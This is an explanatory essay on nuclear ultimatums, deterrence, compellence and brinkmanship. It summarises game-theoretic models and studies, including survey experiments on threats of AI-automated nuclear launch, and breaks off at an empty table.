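# Nuclear ultimatums and escalation: how mistakes, misperception and individual judgement can lead to a launch

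## What is a nuclear ultimatum, and why is it hard to believe?

A nuclear ultimatum is a demand by a nuclear-armed state that sets a deadline and threatens, openly or implicitly, a nuclear attack if the target refuses. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. An ultimatum usually comes during a nuclear crisis, a confrontation that involves at least one of these states and in which the chance of fighting has risen sharply. Few crises lead to an ultimatum. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, looked for every demand since 1945 that a government had backed with a nuclear threat, with or without a deadline, and found ten, in nine disputes.

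One of the ten came from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In November 1958 he gave American, British and French forces six months to leave West Berlin, the part of the city they had occupied since the Second World War. The three governments refused, and their forces stayed. Refusing is easy to justify in theory, because carrying out a nuclear threat could have destroyed the Soviet Union as well.

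### Deterrence and compellence

Most nuclear threats are meant for deterrence, which means keeping an opponent from doing something. An ultimatum like Khrushchev's is meant for compellence, which means making an opponent do something or undo what it has done. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) distinguishes the two by the status quo, which a deterrent threat protects and a compellent threat seeks to change. But governments often disagree about what the status quo is, and a threat to make someone stop what they are already doing falls in between.

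Deterrence between the largest nuclear powers rests on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Missile submarines are the usual example, since an attacker cannot easily find them. Where both sides have this capability, a government that starts a nuclear war should expect to lose its own cities. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's homeland is still fairly easy to believe, but a threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally is less so. Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the United States would launch its missiles to defend France.

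Schelling, an economist, coined the word "compellence" and gave most of the reasons why theorists think it is harder than deterrence. A state that deters can set up its threat and wait for the opponent to decide whether to trigger it, while a state that compels has to make the first move. Schelling compared deterrence to parking a car across a road, which leaves any collision up to the oncoming driver. An oncoming driver who wants the road cleared has a more complicated task, because he has to go too fast to stop while still leaving the other car time to move. A very large bomb can deter without being used if the threat works, but a threat to use it to compel is "not believable until the bomb is actually thrown", and by then the damage is done.

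Giving in to a compellent threat is also easy for others to see. A government deterred from invading its neighbour can say that it never meant to, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim after the crisis of October 1962 that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. Humiliation makes a government less willing to comply, and people often reject an offer they find unfair even when rejecting it leaves them worse off.

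Downes and Glaser cite empirical studies that support Schelling's view. The comparison needs some care because successful deterrence is hard to identify. Nobody can prove that the opponent would otherwise have attacked.

### What an ultimatum contains

The demand has to specify what the target must do and how much of it. Schelling noted that "Stop where you are" is clear, while "Go back" leaves open how far. But if journalists know exactly what the sender asked for, the target cannot comply quietly, so a vaguer or private demand may be easier to accept.

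An ultimatum needs a deadline because without one the target can simply wait. During the Cuban missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told his Soviet counterpart that he was prepared to wait for an answer until hell froze over. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues in *National Security Strategy* (2014) that this was bad strategy, since the Soviets could have kept delaying until their missiles were ready to fire. A deadline can also be too short, because a target that cannot comply in time, such as one given an afternoon to dismantle its missile sites, has no reason to try.

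The penalty has to be worse for the target than complying. Khrushchev threatened an indirect penalty. East Germany would take control of the routes into West Berlin, and any Western attempt to force a way through would risk war with the Soviet Union. In 1959 he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks, "our rockets will fly automatically."

Senders most often neglect the last part, a promise that compliance will end the matter. "One more step and I shoot" gives the other person a choice only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops. The target of a deterrent threat can see the promise being kept each day that it stays behind the line and isn't attacked, but the target of an ultimatum has to give something up first and then hope that no second demand follows. If it concludes that it will be attacked whatever it does, it no longer has a reason to comply and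 now has a reason to strike first.

### The three-step game

In its simplest form, an ultimatum is a game of three moves. The sender makes a demand or keeps quiet, the target accepts or refuses, and after a refusal the sender punishes the target or backs down. Slantchev works through a game like this in his lecture notes, once with a sender for whom war would be ruinous and once with a sender who could bear it. His numbers are purely illustrative. Each one measures how good or bad an outcome is for one side, with zero meaning that no crisis occurs.

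| How the game ends | War ruinous for the sender | War bearable for the sender |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | sender 0, target 0 | sender 0, target 0 |
| Target accepts | sender 10, target −10 | sender 10, target −10 |
| Target refuses, sender backs down | sender −10, target 10 | sender −10, target 10 |
| Target refuses, sender attacks | sender −12, target −12 | sender −1, target −15 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move, because the target's best choice depends on what the sender will do next. If war would be ruinous for the sender, then after a refusal it loses 12 by attacking and 10 by backing down, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it refuses, because it loses 10 by accepting and gains 10 when the sender backs down. The sender can foresee the refusal, so it does better to make no demand.

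If the sender would lose only 1 in a war, it now prefers attacking to backing down. The target therefore expects an attack and gives in, since it would rather lose 10 than 15. The target's decision changes because of the sender's new preference, not because war has become slightly worse for the target. Even a loss of 12 would have been worse than giving in.

If the threatened penalty is a nuclear strike on a state with second-strike capability, the sender's loss from carrying out its threat might be 1,000 instead of 12 (again an illustration), far more than it would lose through the embarrassment of backing down. A target that believes the sender is rational should therefore refuse the demand. This is called the credibility problem, where credibility is how far the target believes the sender will carry out its threat. A more destructive weapon does not solve the problem, because it gives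 the sender a stronger reason not to use it.

A bluff can still work in the mathematical model. Suppose the sender plans to attack if refused, and the target, expecting this, plans to accept. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. The target never refuses, so nobody finds out that the sender would have backed down. Slantchev applies a stricter test, proposed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, that requires each plan to make sense at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The bluff fails this test at the last move, because a sender who had been refused would do better to back down than to attack.

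The argument also assumes that the target knows which kind of sender it faces. Suppose it is unsure, and expects an attack with probability *p*. With the figures in the right-hand column, refusing is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 15 × *p*, or 10 − 25*p*, to the target. Accepting is worth −10, so the target does better by accepting only when *p* is above 80 per cent. If an attack would leave the target with −1,000 instead of −15, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. A larger penalty makes a rational sender less likely to act, but it also lowers the probability of attack at which the target would rather give in. Much of the disagreement about nuclear threats is about which effect is stronger.

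A nuclear threat can be hard to believe even when the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, argue that a nuclear strike may destroy the territory in dispute, that it would bring sanctions and isolation on the sender, and that senders of compellent threats seldom have their own survival at stake. They examined 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states got everything they demanded without using force in 20 per cent of cases, against 32 per cent for other states. Once they allowed for other influences, such as the balance of conventional power, the difference was not statistically significant. By Downes and Glaser's count, however, only six of the fifty pairings of a nuclear-armed sender with a target in that collection involved a nuclear threat. The figures are therefore good evidence that having nuclear weapons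 does little to help a state get what it demands in general, but thin evidence about what happens when a leader openly threatens to use them.

### Other routes to nuclear use

In the game, a nuclear war can begin only if the sender decides to attack. Strategists call this deliberate escalation, and the American bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 is the clearest example.

Escalation can also be inadvertent, when a side acts deliberately but fails to foresee the effect on its opponent. An air force fighting a conventional war might bomb radar stations to protect its pilots. If the other side relies on those radars to detect incoming missiles, it may mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear attack.

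Accidental escalation comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. Slantchev points out that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a small attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling back to earth. If retaliation were fully automatic, one such false alarm would start a war. The US Strategic Air Command designed its Cold War bomber procedures to guard against this danger. In a crisis, crews would fly to holding points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to go on, so a crew whose radio failed would return without attacking.

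These routes can combine. A false alarm does not cause a launch by itself if a person still has to decide, but it can force that decision on them when nobody intended to.

### Who decides, and how fast

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This sole authority covers a first strike as well as retaliation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), the president may ask senior officers for advice, but they must transmit and carry out the order once it is given. The rule dates from 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Russian doctrine also gives the decision to the president. In India and Pakistan it formally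 belongs to a council under the prime minister.

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. Satellites and radars must detect the launch, officers must judge whether it is real, and any order to retaliate needs time to reach the crews. By the usual estimates, this leaves a president about ten minutes to decide, and possibly fewer. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, argue in a proposal published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that these procedures favour speed over deliberation and that leaders need more than minutes to decide.

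In the three-step game, "the sender" may therefore be one person, short of time and perhaps misinformed, who weighs the shame of backing down very differently from the country as a whole. A target that expects the sender to act rationally is then depending on that person's reasoning at the time.

### The puzzle

Leaders have not treated nuclear ultimatums as harmless, even though the backward reasoning implies that they are. George Perkovich, a specialist in nuclear strategy, writes in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) that when Russian forces faced defeat around the Ukrainian city of Kherson in autumn 2022, nuclear danger loomed larger than at any time since the Cuban crisis. In April 2026, as his deadline for Iran approached, President Donald Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and many people feared that he meant nuclear weapons.

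Of the ten threats on their list, Downes and Glaser judge three to be plausible successes: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, American pressure over Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat in 1969 that helped to bring China back to border talks. They do not claim that nuclear fear was the only cause in any of these cases, and both governments gained something over Cuba. Japan could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its surrender is consistent with the theory. But China had a small arsenal by 1969, and the Soviet Union could have destroyed American cities in 1962. The strict logic of the three-step game implies that Khrushchev should have called Kennedy's bluff and left the missiles in Cuba, but he was shipping them home within weeks. Schelling's explanation was that a leader who could never credibly promise a nuclear war can still credibly create a risk of one.

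## How can a threat that would destroy the sender still win a concession?

Schelling explained this kind of risk with the example of two climbers roped together on a mountainside. If the first threatens to jump unless the second does what he wants, the second has little reason to believe him, because the jump would kill them both. But the first climber can walk down to steep, loose ground and stay there. Either of them might then slip by accident and drag the other down, and the second can end the danger by giving in.

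In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, rather than the cliff edge people talk about, where someone can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Neither the climber nor anyone watching knows quite how much more dangerous the next few steps are. In brinkmanship, one side raises a risk of disaster that both sides share, hoping that the other will give way first. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", because the person who makes it does not fully control whether it comes true. *Arms and Influence* (1966) describes nuclear confrontations as competitions in risk-taking, which test nerve more than military strength.

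### Where the chance comes from

To make such a threat work, a leader has to do something that leaves both governments less sure of keeping the situation under control, such as putting forces on alert, sending troops into a disputed area, introducing a new weapon or allying with a headstrong government. Talking is not enough. If he says that he *may* attack, he admits that the decision is still his, and the target will guess that he would rather not. Nor can he simply announce that his readiness for all-out war has risen from 2 per cent yesterday to 7 per cent today.

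These actions create autonomous risk, the chance that a crisis becomes a nuclear war without a deliberate decision to start one. Schelling attributed this risk to the ordinary workings of government as well as to false alarms and other accidents. What a government does in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, whether a particular study is ready, or whether an official with delegated authority judges the matter differently from the president. Even cool-headed leaders therefore cannot predict exactly how their own side will respond.

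He applied the idea to Berlin, where Khrushchev's ultimatum was still recent. If the Soviet side closed the roads and the West sent an armoured column, the column might be far too weak to win a battle, but it could still put pressure on Soviet leaders by creating the risk of a war that both sides badly wanted to avoid and might be unable to prevent. He saw Western troops in Europe similarly, as a series of trip wires, each with some chance every day of setting off a larger war.

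Threatening a risk of war rather than certain war also leaves the sender better off if the threat fails. A leader who threatens certain war and is refused has to fight or lose his credibility. If he threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war, he can carry out the threat and still have a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding war. Avoiding war once does not discredit his next threat either, since someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has little reason to think the second will be safer.

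When the aim is compellence, the sender usually has to start the danger before the target complies and keep it going until it does. In Schelling's example, rocking a rowing boat until the other person rows is more convincing than saying "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both". His ideal instrument would be a small box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day with a known chance of starting a total war, and that its owner cannot switch off until the other side complies. The chance has to be small, because the target needs time to comply and the sender is in danger too. At 1 per cent a week, his example figure, the total chance of disaster would reach almost 10 per cent after ten weeks, so the tactic is poorly suited to demands that take months to meet.

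### How much risk is enough

Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott object that the leverage depends on how well individual leaders tolerate risk and control their emotions. It still helps to work out first what calm, calculating leaders would do. All the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that conceding would cost the target 10, that a war would cost it 1,000, and that it loses nothing if it refuses and no war follows. If a refusal leads to war with probability *q*, refusing costs the target 1,000 × *q* on average. It does better to concede as soon as *q* is above 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 per cent. This figure is the target's resolve, the highest risk of disaster that it will accept rather than give way. (If the target also gained 10 in prestige by making the sender back down, as in the three-step game, the figure would be about 2 per cent.)

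The sender gains 10 if the target concedes, loses 1,000 in a war and loses 2 if it has to back down. If it could be sure that the target would concede, it could threaten as much as it liked, because it would never have to carry out the threat. But Schelling pointed out several ways in which a threat can fail. The sender may have misjudged how much the target cares. The message may not get through, or the target may already have committed itself to refusing, or may be unable to comply. Let 25 per cent of targets be of this kind and never yield at any risk. The sender's average result is then

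0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × [1,000 × *q* + 2 × (1 − *q*)] = 7 − 249.5 × *q*

which is above zero as long as *q* is below about 2.8 per cent. A threat worth making therefore has to meet two conditions. The risk must be high enough to move those targets that can be moved, which here means more than 1 per cent, and low enough for the sender to bear when it meets one of the others, which means less than 2.8 per cent.

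If 50 per cent of targets never yield, the same sum gives 4 − 499 × *q*, and the highest risk worth taking drops to about 0.8 per cent. That is below the 1 per cent needed to make any target yield, so no threat is worth making. With these figures, threats stop being worthwhile once about 45 per cent of targets will never yield.

| Risk of war after a refusal | Sender's average result if 25% never yield | Sender's average result if 50% never yield |
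|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (too low to move any target) | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Just over 1% | 4.5 | −1.0 |
| 2% | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| 5% | −5.5 | −21.0 |
| 100% | −242.5 | −495.0 |

The sender does best with the smallest risk that wins the concession. In the bottom row the target believes the threat completely, but the result is by far the worst because the sender has to go to war a quarter or half of the time.

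The 5 per cent row is the most worrying because a sender could end up there by mistake. A sender who means to create a 1 per cent risk can expect to gain about 4.5. If its actions in fact create a 5 per cent risk, it can expect to lose about 5.5 with the same demand and the same targets. In a real crisis nobody can measure either risk. A naval commander who follows a ship too closely, or an alert that goes further than the leader ordered, could raise the risk by that much, and the leader might never find out.

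The target can misjudge the risk as well. Suppose the sender creates a risk of 2 per cent and the target believes it is 0.5 per cent. The target refuses, though it would have given in had it known the true risk, and both sides still face the 2 per cent risk. The sender may then decide that it needs to frighten the target more, which can start repeated rounds of escalation.

The disaster may also happen before the target has had time to comply. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls out a gun. The driver floors the accelerator and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, and by then it may crash before he can wind the window down. In the illustration, suppose the sender runs half of the full risk even when the target complies as quickly as it can. With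 25 per cent of targets immovable, the ceiling then falls from 2.8 to about 1.1 per cent, barely above the 1 per cent needed to move any target.

The calculation favours small threats by assuming, for simplicity, that a fixed share of targets will refuse whatever the risk and that the rest will all give way at the same point. Schelling compared this to a world where some burglars steal for money and can be deterred by the prospect of prison, while others steal for fun and can't be deterred. If burglars differed by degrees instead, a higher risk of prison would deter more of them. If targets also differ by degrees, a rational sender may have reason to create more than the minimum risk.

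### Why a rational target may refuse

A government that refuses to concede may be rational and have received the threat. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed how a rational government can make an ultimatum that another rational government refuses, leading to war even though both would have preferred a settlement.

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Suppose two people have to divide $100. Either can choose to fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or even $31 and $69. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on one of these splits.

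A threat that would destroy the sender can still win a concession partly because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. In Fearon's model, the sender makes a single demand, and the target either accepts it or goes to war. The sender does not know how much the target would mind a war. A larger demand gains the sender more if the target accepts it, but the target is more likely to refuse it.

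Again with invented figures, suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost the sender 0.2, so fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, to it. The target's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only the target knows it. A target whose cost is 0.1 expects 0.4 from a war, so it will concede at most 0.6 of the prize.

If the sender asks for 0.5, every target accepts. If it asks for 0.6, the quarter of targets whose costs are below 0.1 refuse. The sender then gets 0.6 three times in four and otherwise fights a war worth 0.3 to it, which averages 0.525. Asking for 0.7 would lead half of the targets to fight and lower the average to 0.5. The best demand is therefore 0.6, and a sender that makes it knowingly accepts a one-in-four chance of a war that can happen without either side making a mistake in its reasoning.

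How much risk the sender should take depends on how much it would lose in a war. In this example, its best demand is 0.5 plus half the amount by which that loss falls short of 0.4. A sender that would lose 0.4 gets only 0.1 from fighting. If it demands 0.6, its average result is 0.475, which is worse than the 0.5 it could have had safely. A sender that would lose 0.4 or more does best to demand 0.5 and run no risk.

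A nuclear war between two states with second-strike capability would cost each of them many times the value of almost anything in dispute, which puts the sender far above 0.4. If the target is also certain to lose more than the prize is worth, it would accept any demand rather than fight, so the chance of a refusal is again zero. Either way, mutual nuclear ruin leaves no calculated gamble in this model. This does not mean that a nuclear state can demand whatever it likes, because the model treats every refusal as a decision to fight. A real target can refuse and wait to see whether the sender acts, which brings back the credibility problem. But a war between rational governments that understand what nuclear war would do to them has to come from error or misjudgement. One side may wrongly believe that the other will back down or that it can keep a nuclear exchange small, or the autonomous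 risk that Schelling described may come true.

Governments could avoid many misjudgements if the target could tell the sender where its limit was. Fearon argues that this fails because every target has a reason to claim that it would rather fight. If the sender made smaller demands of governments that sounded determined, they would all sound determined, so the sender would learn nothing. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Berlin that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and they meant it. The German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings made little impression.

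A warning is more credible if it involves something a bluffing government would be unwilling to do, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would embarrass its leader if he broke it. Many of these signals work because they raise the chance of war. Fearon's determined government and Schelling's climber on the slope can therefore act in much the same way, though the government is trying to show how much risk it will bear and the climber is trying to create more risk than the other side can bear.

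Fearon also traces some refusals to the fear of a second demand, which is harder to resist if the first concession has weakened the target. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries went to war. The same fear increases what the target of a nuclear ultimatum expects to lose by conceding. In the earlier illustration, a target that expected further demands and put this loss at 50 instead of 10 would hold out until the risk of war passed 5 per cent, far above the risk the sender could accept.

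### Making the punishment automatic

Rather than take a small chance of disaster, the sender might try to make certain that it would punish defiance. Strategists often explain this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window no longer has to persuade the other that he won't swerve. The nuclear equivalent is a system that launches automatically if the target crosses a line. Unless programmed otherwise, it would launch regardless of what retaliation might do to the country that built it.

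The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation in the 1980s with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), the system looked for signs of a nuclear explosion and for the loss of the Soviet military leadership. If it found both, three officers in a deep bunker were to launch small command rockets, which would fly across the country and set off all the remaining missiles, so people still had a part in the decision. Because the system responded to a nuclear attack that had already happened, it could make retaliation more certain, but it would not have made Khrushchev's demand over Berlin more believable.

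In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider its own automated system because new weapons were leaving leaders less time to respond. Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, criticized the idea, mainly because removing people from the process could lead to an accidental launch.

Using the earlier numbers, if a refusal always brings war, the sender loses 1,000 when the target refuses and gains 10 when it gives in. The sender therefore has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the target will give in. Even if every target gave in, a 1 per cent chance that the system would fire by mistake would wipe out the gain. The credibility problem also remains, because somebody has to switch the system on. A target can reason that a sane leader would not do so, or would keep a secret way of turning it off.

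*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports three survey experiments in Britain on what would happen if the target were convinced that the machine was running. Two were with members of the public and one was with members of parliament (MPs). All participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without openly threatening a nuclear attack. Participants then answered questions about what Russia would do and what Britain should do.

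Participants then read a version in which Russia explicitly threatened to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had crossed the line. Some read that Putin would decide whether to launch. Others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

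The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 54 per cent supported crossing it anyway. After an explicit threat of either kind, the figures were 56 and 45 per cent. Participants who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. They also put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, even if NATO held back, 13 points higher.

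That survey's wording may have exaggerated the difference, because it said that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin". Schwartz and Horowitz removed that phrase and ran the survey again in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly more willing to back down.

In October 2024 they put the same milder wording to 117 MPs, each of whom read all three versions.

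| Average answer from MPs | Vague warning | Explicit threat, no automation | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs found the automated threat no more credible than the ordinary nuclear threat, and they did not think it made an accident significantly more likely. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a machine, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. The surveys did not test either explanation.

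The evidence that automatic punishment strengthens a threat is real but inconsistent. Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both surveys, but not to MPs. It made people more willing to back down in the first public survey and among MPs, but not in the second public survey. The surveys also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was running. Convincing the other side of this would be the hardest part for a real sender, and Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about it could weaken the threat.

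The answers also do not fit the simple arithmetic. A target that yields at a 1 per cent risk of war should give in long before 39 per cent, yet 45 per cent of the first group still favoured crossing the line after an explicit nuclear threat. Part of the reason may be that Putin threatened to use at least one weapon, which is not the same as total war, and that the participants cared a good deal about defending an ally. Survey participants also do not face the consequences of their choices. The results are better evidence of which threats people find more frightening than of the point at which a government would give way.

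Schwartz and Horowitz write explicitly in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the published version of the study, that states should not build such systems, and they warned in *War on the Rocks* that some may be tempted to. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

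## How much risk do two determined sides end up running?

The calculations so far gave the target one decision, to concede or refuse. A real target can also raise the risk itself and leave the sender to decide whether to go on. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) models a crisis in which two governments take turns choosing to quit, attack or escalate. If a government quits, the other side gets what it wants, and if it attacks, it starts a nuclear war. If it escalates, the dispute continues with added autonomous risk. Neither government knows the other's resolve.

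### An auction in risk

A simpler version, in which each side only chooses how long to hold on, comes from Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*. Let *w* be what a government gains by winning, *s* what it loses by giving way and *d* what it loses in a nuclear war. If it runs a risk *r* and then wins, it gets *w* × (1 − *r*) − *d* × *r* on average. Giving way is worth −*s*. The highest risk at which holding on is still as good as giving way is

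resolve = (*w* + *s*) ÷ (*w* + *d*)

With the invented figures used earlier (a gain of 10 from winning, a loss of 10 from giving way and a loss of 1,000 from war), this comes to 20 ÷ 1,010, or about 2 per cent. A leader who expected to lose office if he gave way might put the loss from giving way at 30, which would raise his resolve to about 4 per cent.

Powell compares the crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks, and the side willing to let the danger climb higher wins. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but in a crisis both sides run the risk. That risk equals the lower of the two bids, because the crisis ends when the less determined side quits. If the sender would hold on until the risk reached 3 per cent and the target until it reached 2 per cent, the target would quit at 2 per cent, and each would have run a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe.

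If the target had known this at the start, it would have given way at once. Powell's model therefore produces no crisis when both governments know which of them is more determined, even if neither knows by how much. He expects this to protect small nuclear states from attempts to overthrow their governments, because a government will usually run more risk to stay in power than the United States will run to remove it. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably more determined than the other.

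### Why the more determined side can lose

Resolve is the risk of war a government would accept if it were certain to win. During a crisis it is never certain, so it should quit well before the risk reaches that level. Suppose one more turn carries a 0.5 per cent chance of war. Compared with quitting, the leader whose resolve is 2 per cent ends up 20 better off if the other side gives way during that turn and 990 worse off if war comes. Going on for one more turn is worth it only if he thinks the chance that the other side will give way is above about 25 per cent. For the leader whose resolve is 4 per cent, the threshold is about 12 per cent.

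When these two leaders face each other, the one who cares more about the dispute quits. The sender has a resolve of 2 per cent and goes on because he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the target will give way next turn. The target has a resolve of 4 per cent, but he quits because he has heard that the sender is stubborn and puts the chance that the sender will give way at only 5 per cent.

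Powell found that the side with the greater resolve may lose, and that a government can even become less likely to win as its resolve grows. The 2003 version is more regular. A government holds on longer if it is more resolved or its opponent believes it is, and quits sooner if it thinks its opponent is tough. In one of Powell's examples, each side sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A government whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. He chose the numbers for illustration, but the example shows how leaders can be very reluctant to take each step and still be engaged in brinkmanship.

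Powell found that reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis. One way to understand this is to consider a government that wrongly thinks its opponent is far tougher. It gives way at the start, and nobody runs much risk. If it learns that the two are evenly matched, it may decide to compete.

Missile defence can have a similar effect. A system that stops some incoming warheads reduces what its owner would lose in a war, so the owner's resolve rises. With the earlier figures, a defence that prevented 80 per cent of the damage would raise resolve from 2 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Against an opponent whose resolve is about 10 per cent, that would turn a one-sided contest into a close one. In Powell's calculations for a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state, the chance that a nuclear weapon hits the United States rises as its defences improve, and falls only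 once they are extremely good. This happens even if American leaders know exactly how well the system works, because they have less to lose and so push harder. On average, they still do better than they would without the system.

### What happens as the days pass

In a long crisis, each side learns about the other from the fact that it has not yet quit. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model this for the Cuban missile crisis. Their game has thirteen steps, one for each day. On each day that neither side gives way, there is a chance of catastrophe, set at 1 per cent on the first day, 20 per cent or more in the middle of the crisis and much more towards the end. Each side's payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Each leader's loss from war is known only to that leader and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so 10 per cent of possible leaders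 would never give way because they would rather have a war than lose.

Leaders who fear war most give way first. Those who remain are tougher, so the chance that somebody gives way does not simply rise with the danger. In the game's solution, that chance falls sharply over the last two days. The chance of disaster on the final Saturday is near 50 per cent, and the risk accumulated over the whole crisis is near 60 per cent.

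Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses. They got similar results when they assumed that the most frightened leader thinks a nuclear war is anywhere from 5 to 20 times as bad as losing, but the earlier illustrations made it a hundred times as bad. I would therefore treat the 60 per cent as a sign of how quickly risk can build up in a game like this rather than as a measurement. They also point out that the leaders may have persisted because both were very determined, or because both underestimated the danger until the last two days.

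### More force brings more risk

In the auction, each side chooses only when to quit, so armies play no part. In real crises, a government also chooses how much force to use, and using more can raise both its chance of winning the fighting and the risk of nuclear war. Powell (2015) added this trade-off to his model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*.

In an example with invented numbers, a challenger (the side that wants to change the status quo) can launch either a raid with a 30 per cent chance of success or a full offensive with a 70 per cent chance. Success has a value of 20 and a nuclear war has a value of minus 1,000.

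| Nuclear balance | Raid: risk of nuclear war | Raid: average result | Offensive: risk of nuclear war | Offensive: average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.1% | 5 | 0.2% | 12 |
| Less stable | 0.2% | 4 | 1.5% | −1 |

The challenger does best with the full offensive when the nuclear balance is stable, but settles for the raid when the balance is less stable because the offensive is then too dangerous.

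Powell's model partly supports the stability-instability paradox, an argument made in the 1960s by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Snyder argued that if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they have less reason to avoid a conventional one. In the model, a more stable nuclear balance does make large-scale fighting more likely, but a less stable balance does not bring peace, because it makes small-scale fighting more likely. Powell also found that the challenger uses less force when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender.

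During the Cold War, NATO governments relied on the danger that a conventional war in Europe would turn nuclear. Trager (2024) notes in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that strategists spoke of "coupling" the two kinds of war and avoided saying that they wanted to destabilise anything. In South Asia, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Scholars still disagree about whether the tests encouraged the fighting or it happened despite them.

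A challenger may try to avoid the trade-off by finding a form of attack that works without much escalation. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), having such an option is one of two conditions for coercing a nuclear-armed opponent with limited conventional threats.

### Long wars and short ones

Using less force does not always reduce the nuclear risk. Peter Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) assumes that the risk grows with the length of the fighting, because each extra week gives more time for a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the other side's command posts. Wars tend to last longest when the two armies are evenly matched, so strengthening a weak army may make a war longer and more dangerous, while strengthening an already strong one may make it shorter and safer.

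In Schram's model, a war can end at any moment in a conventional victory or a nuclear exchange. The rate of conventional victory is a constant divided by *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the defender's chance of winning, so more lopsided wars tend to reach a conventional end faster. The figures below use his formula with invented rates: a 0.2 per cent chance of nuclear war per month, and a constant chosen so that an even war would last a year if there were no nuclear risk.

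| Defender's chance of winning | Average length of the war | Chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange |
|---|---|---|
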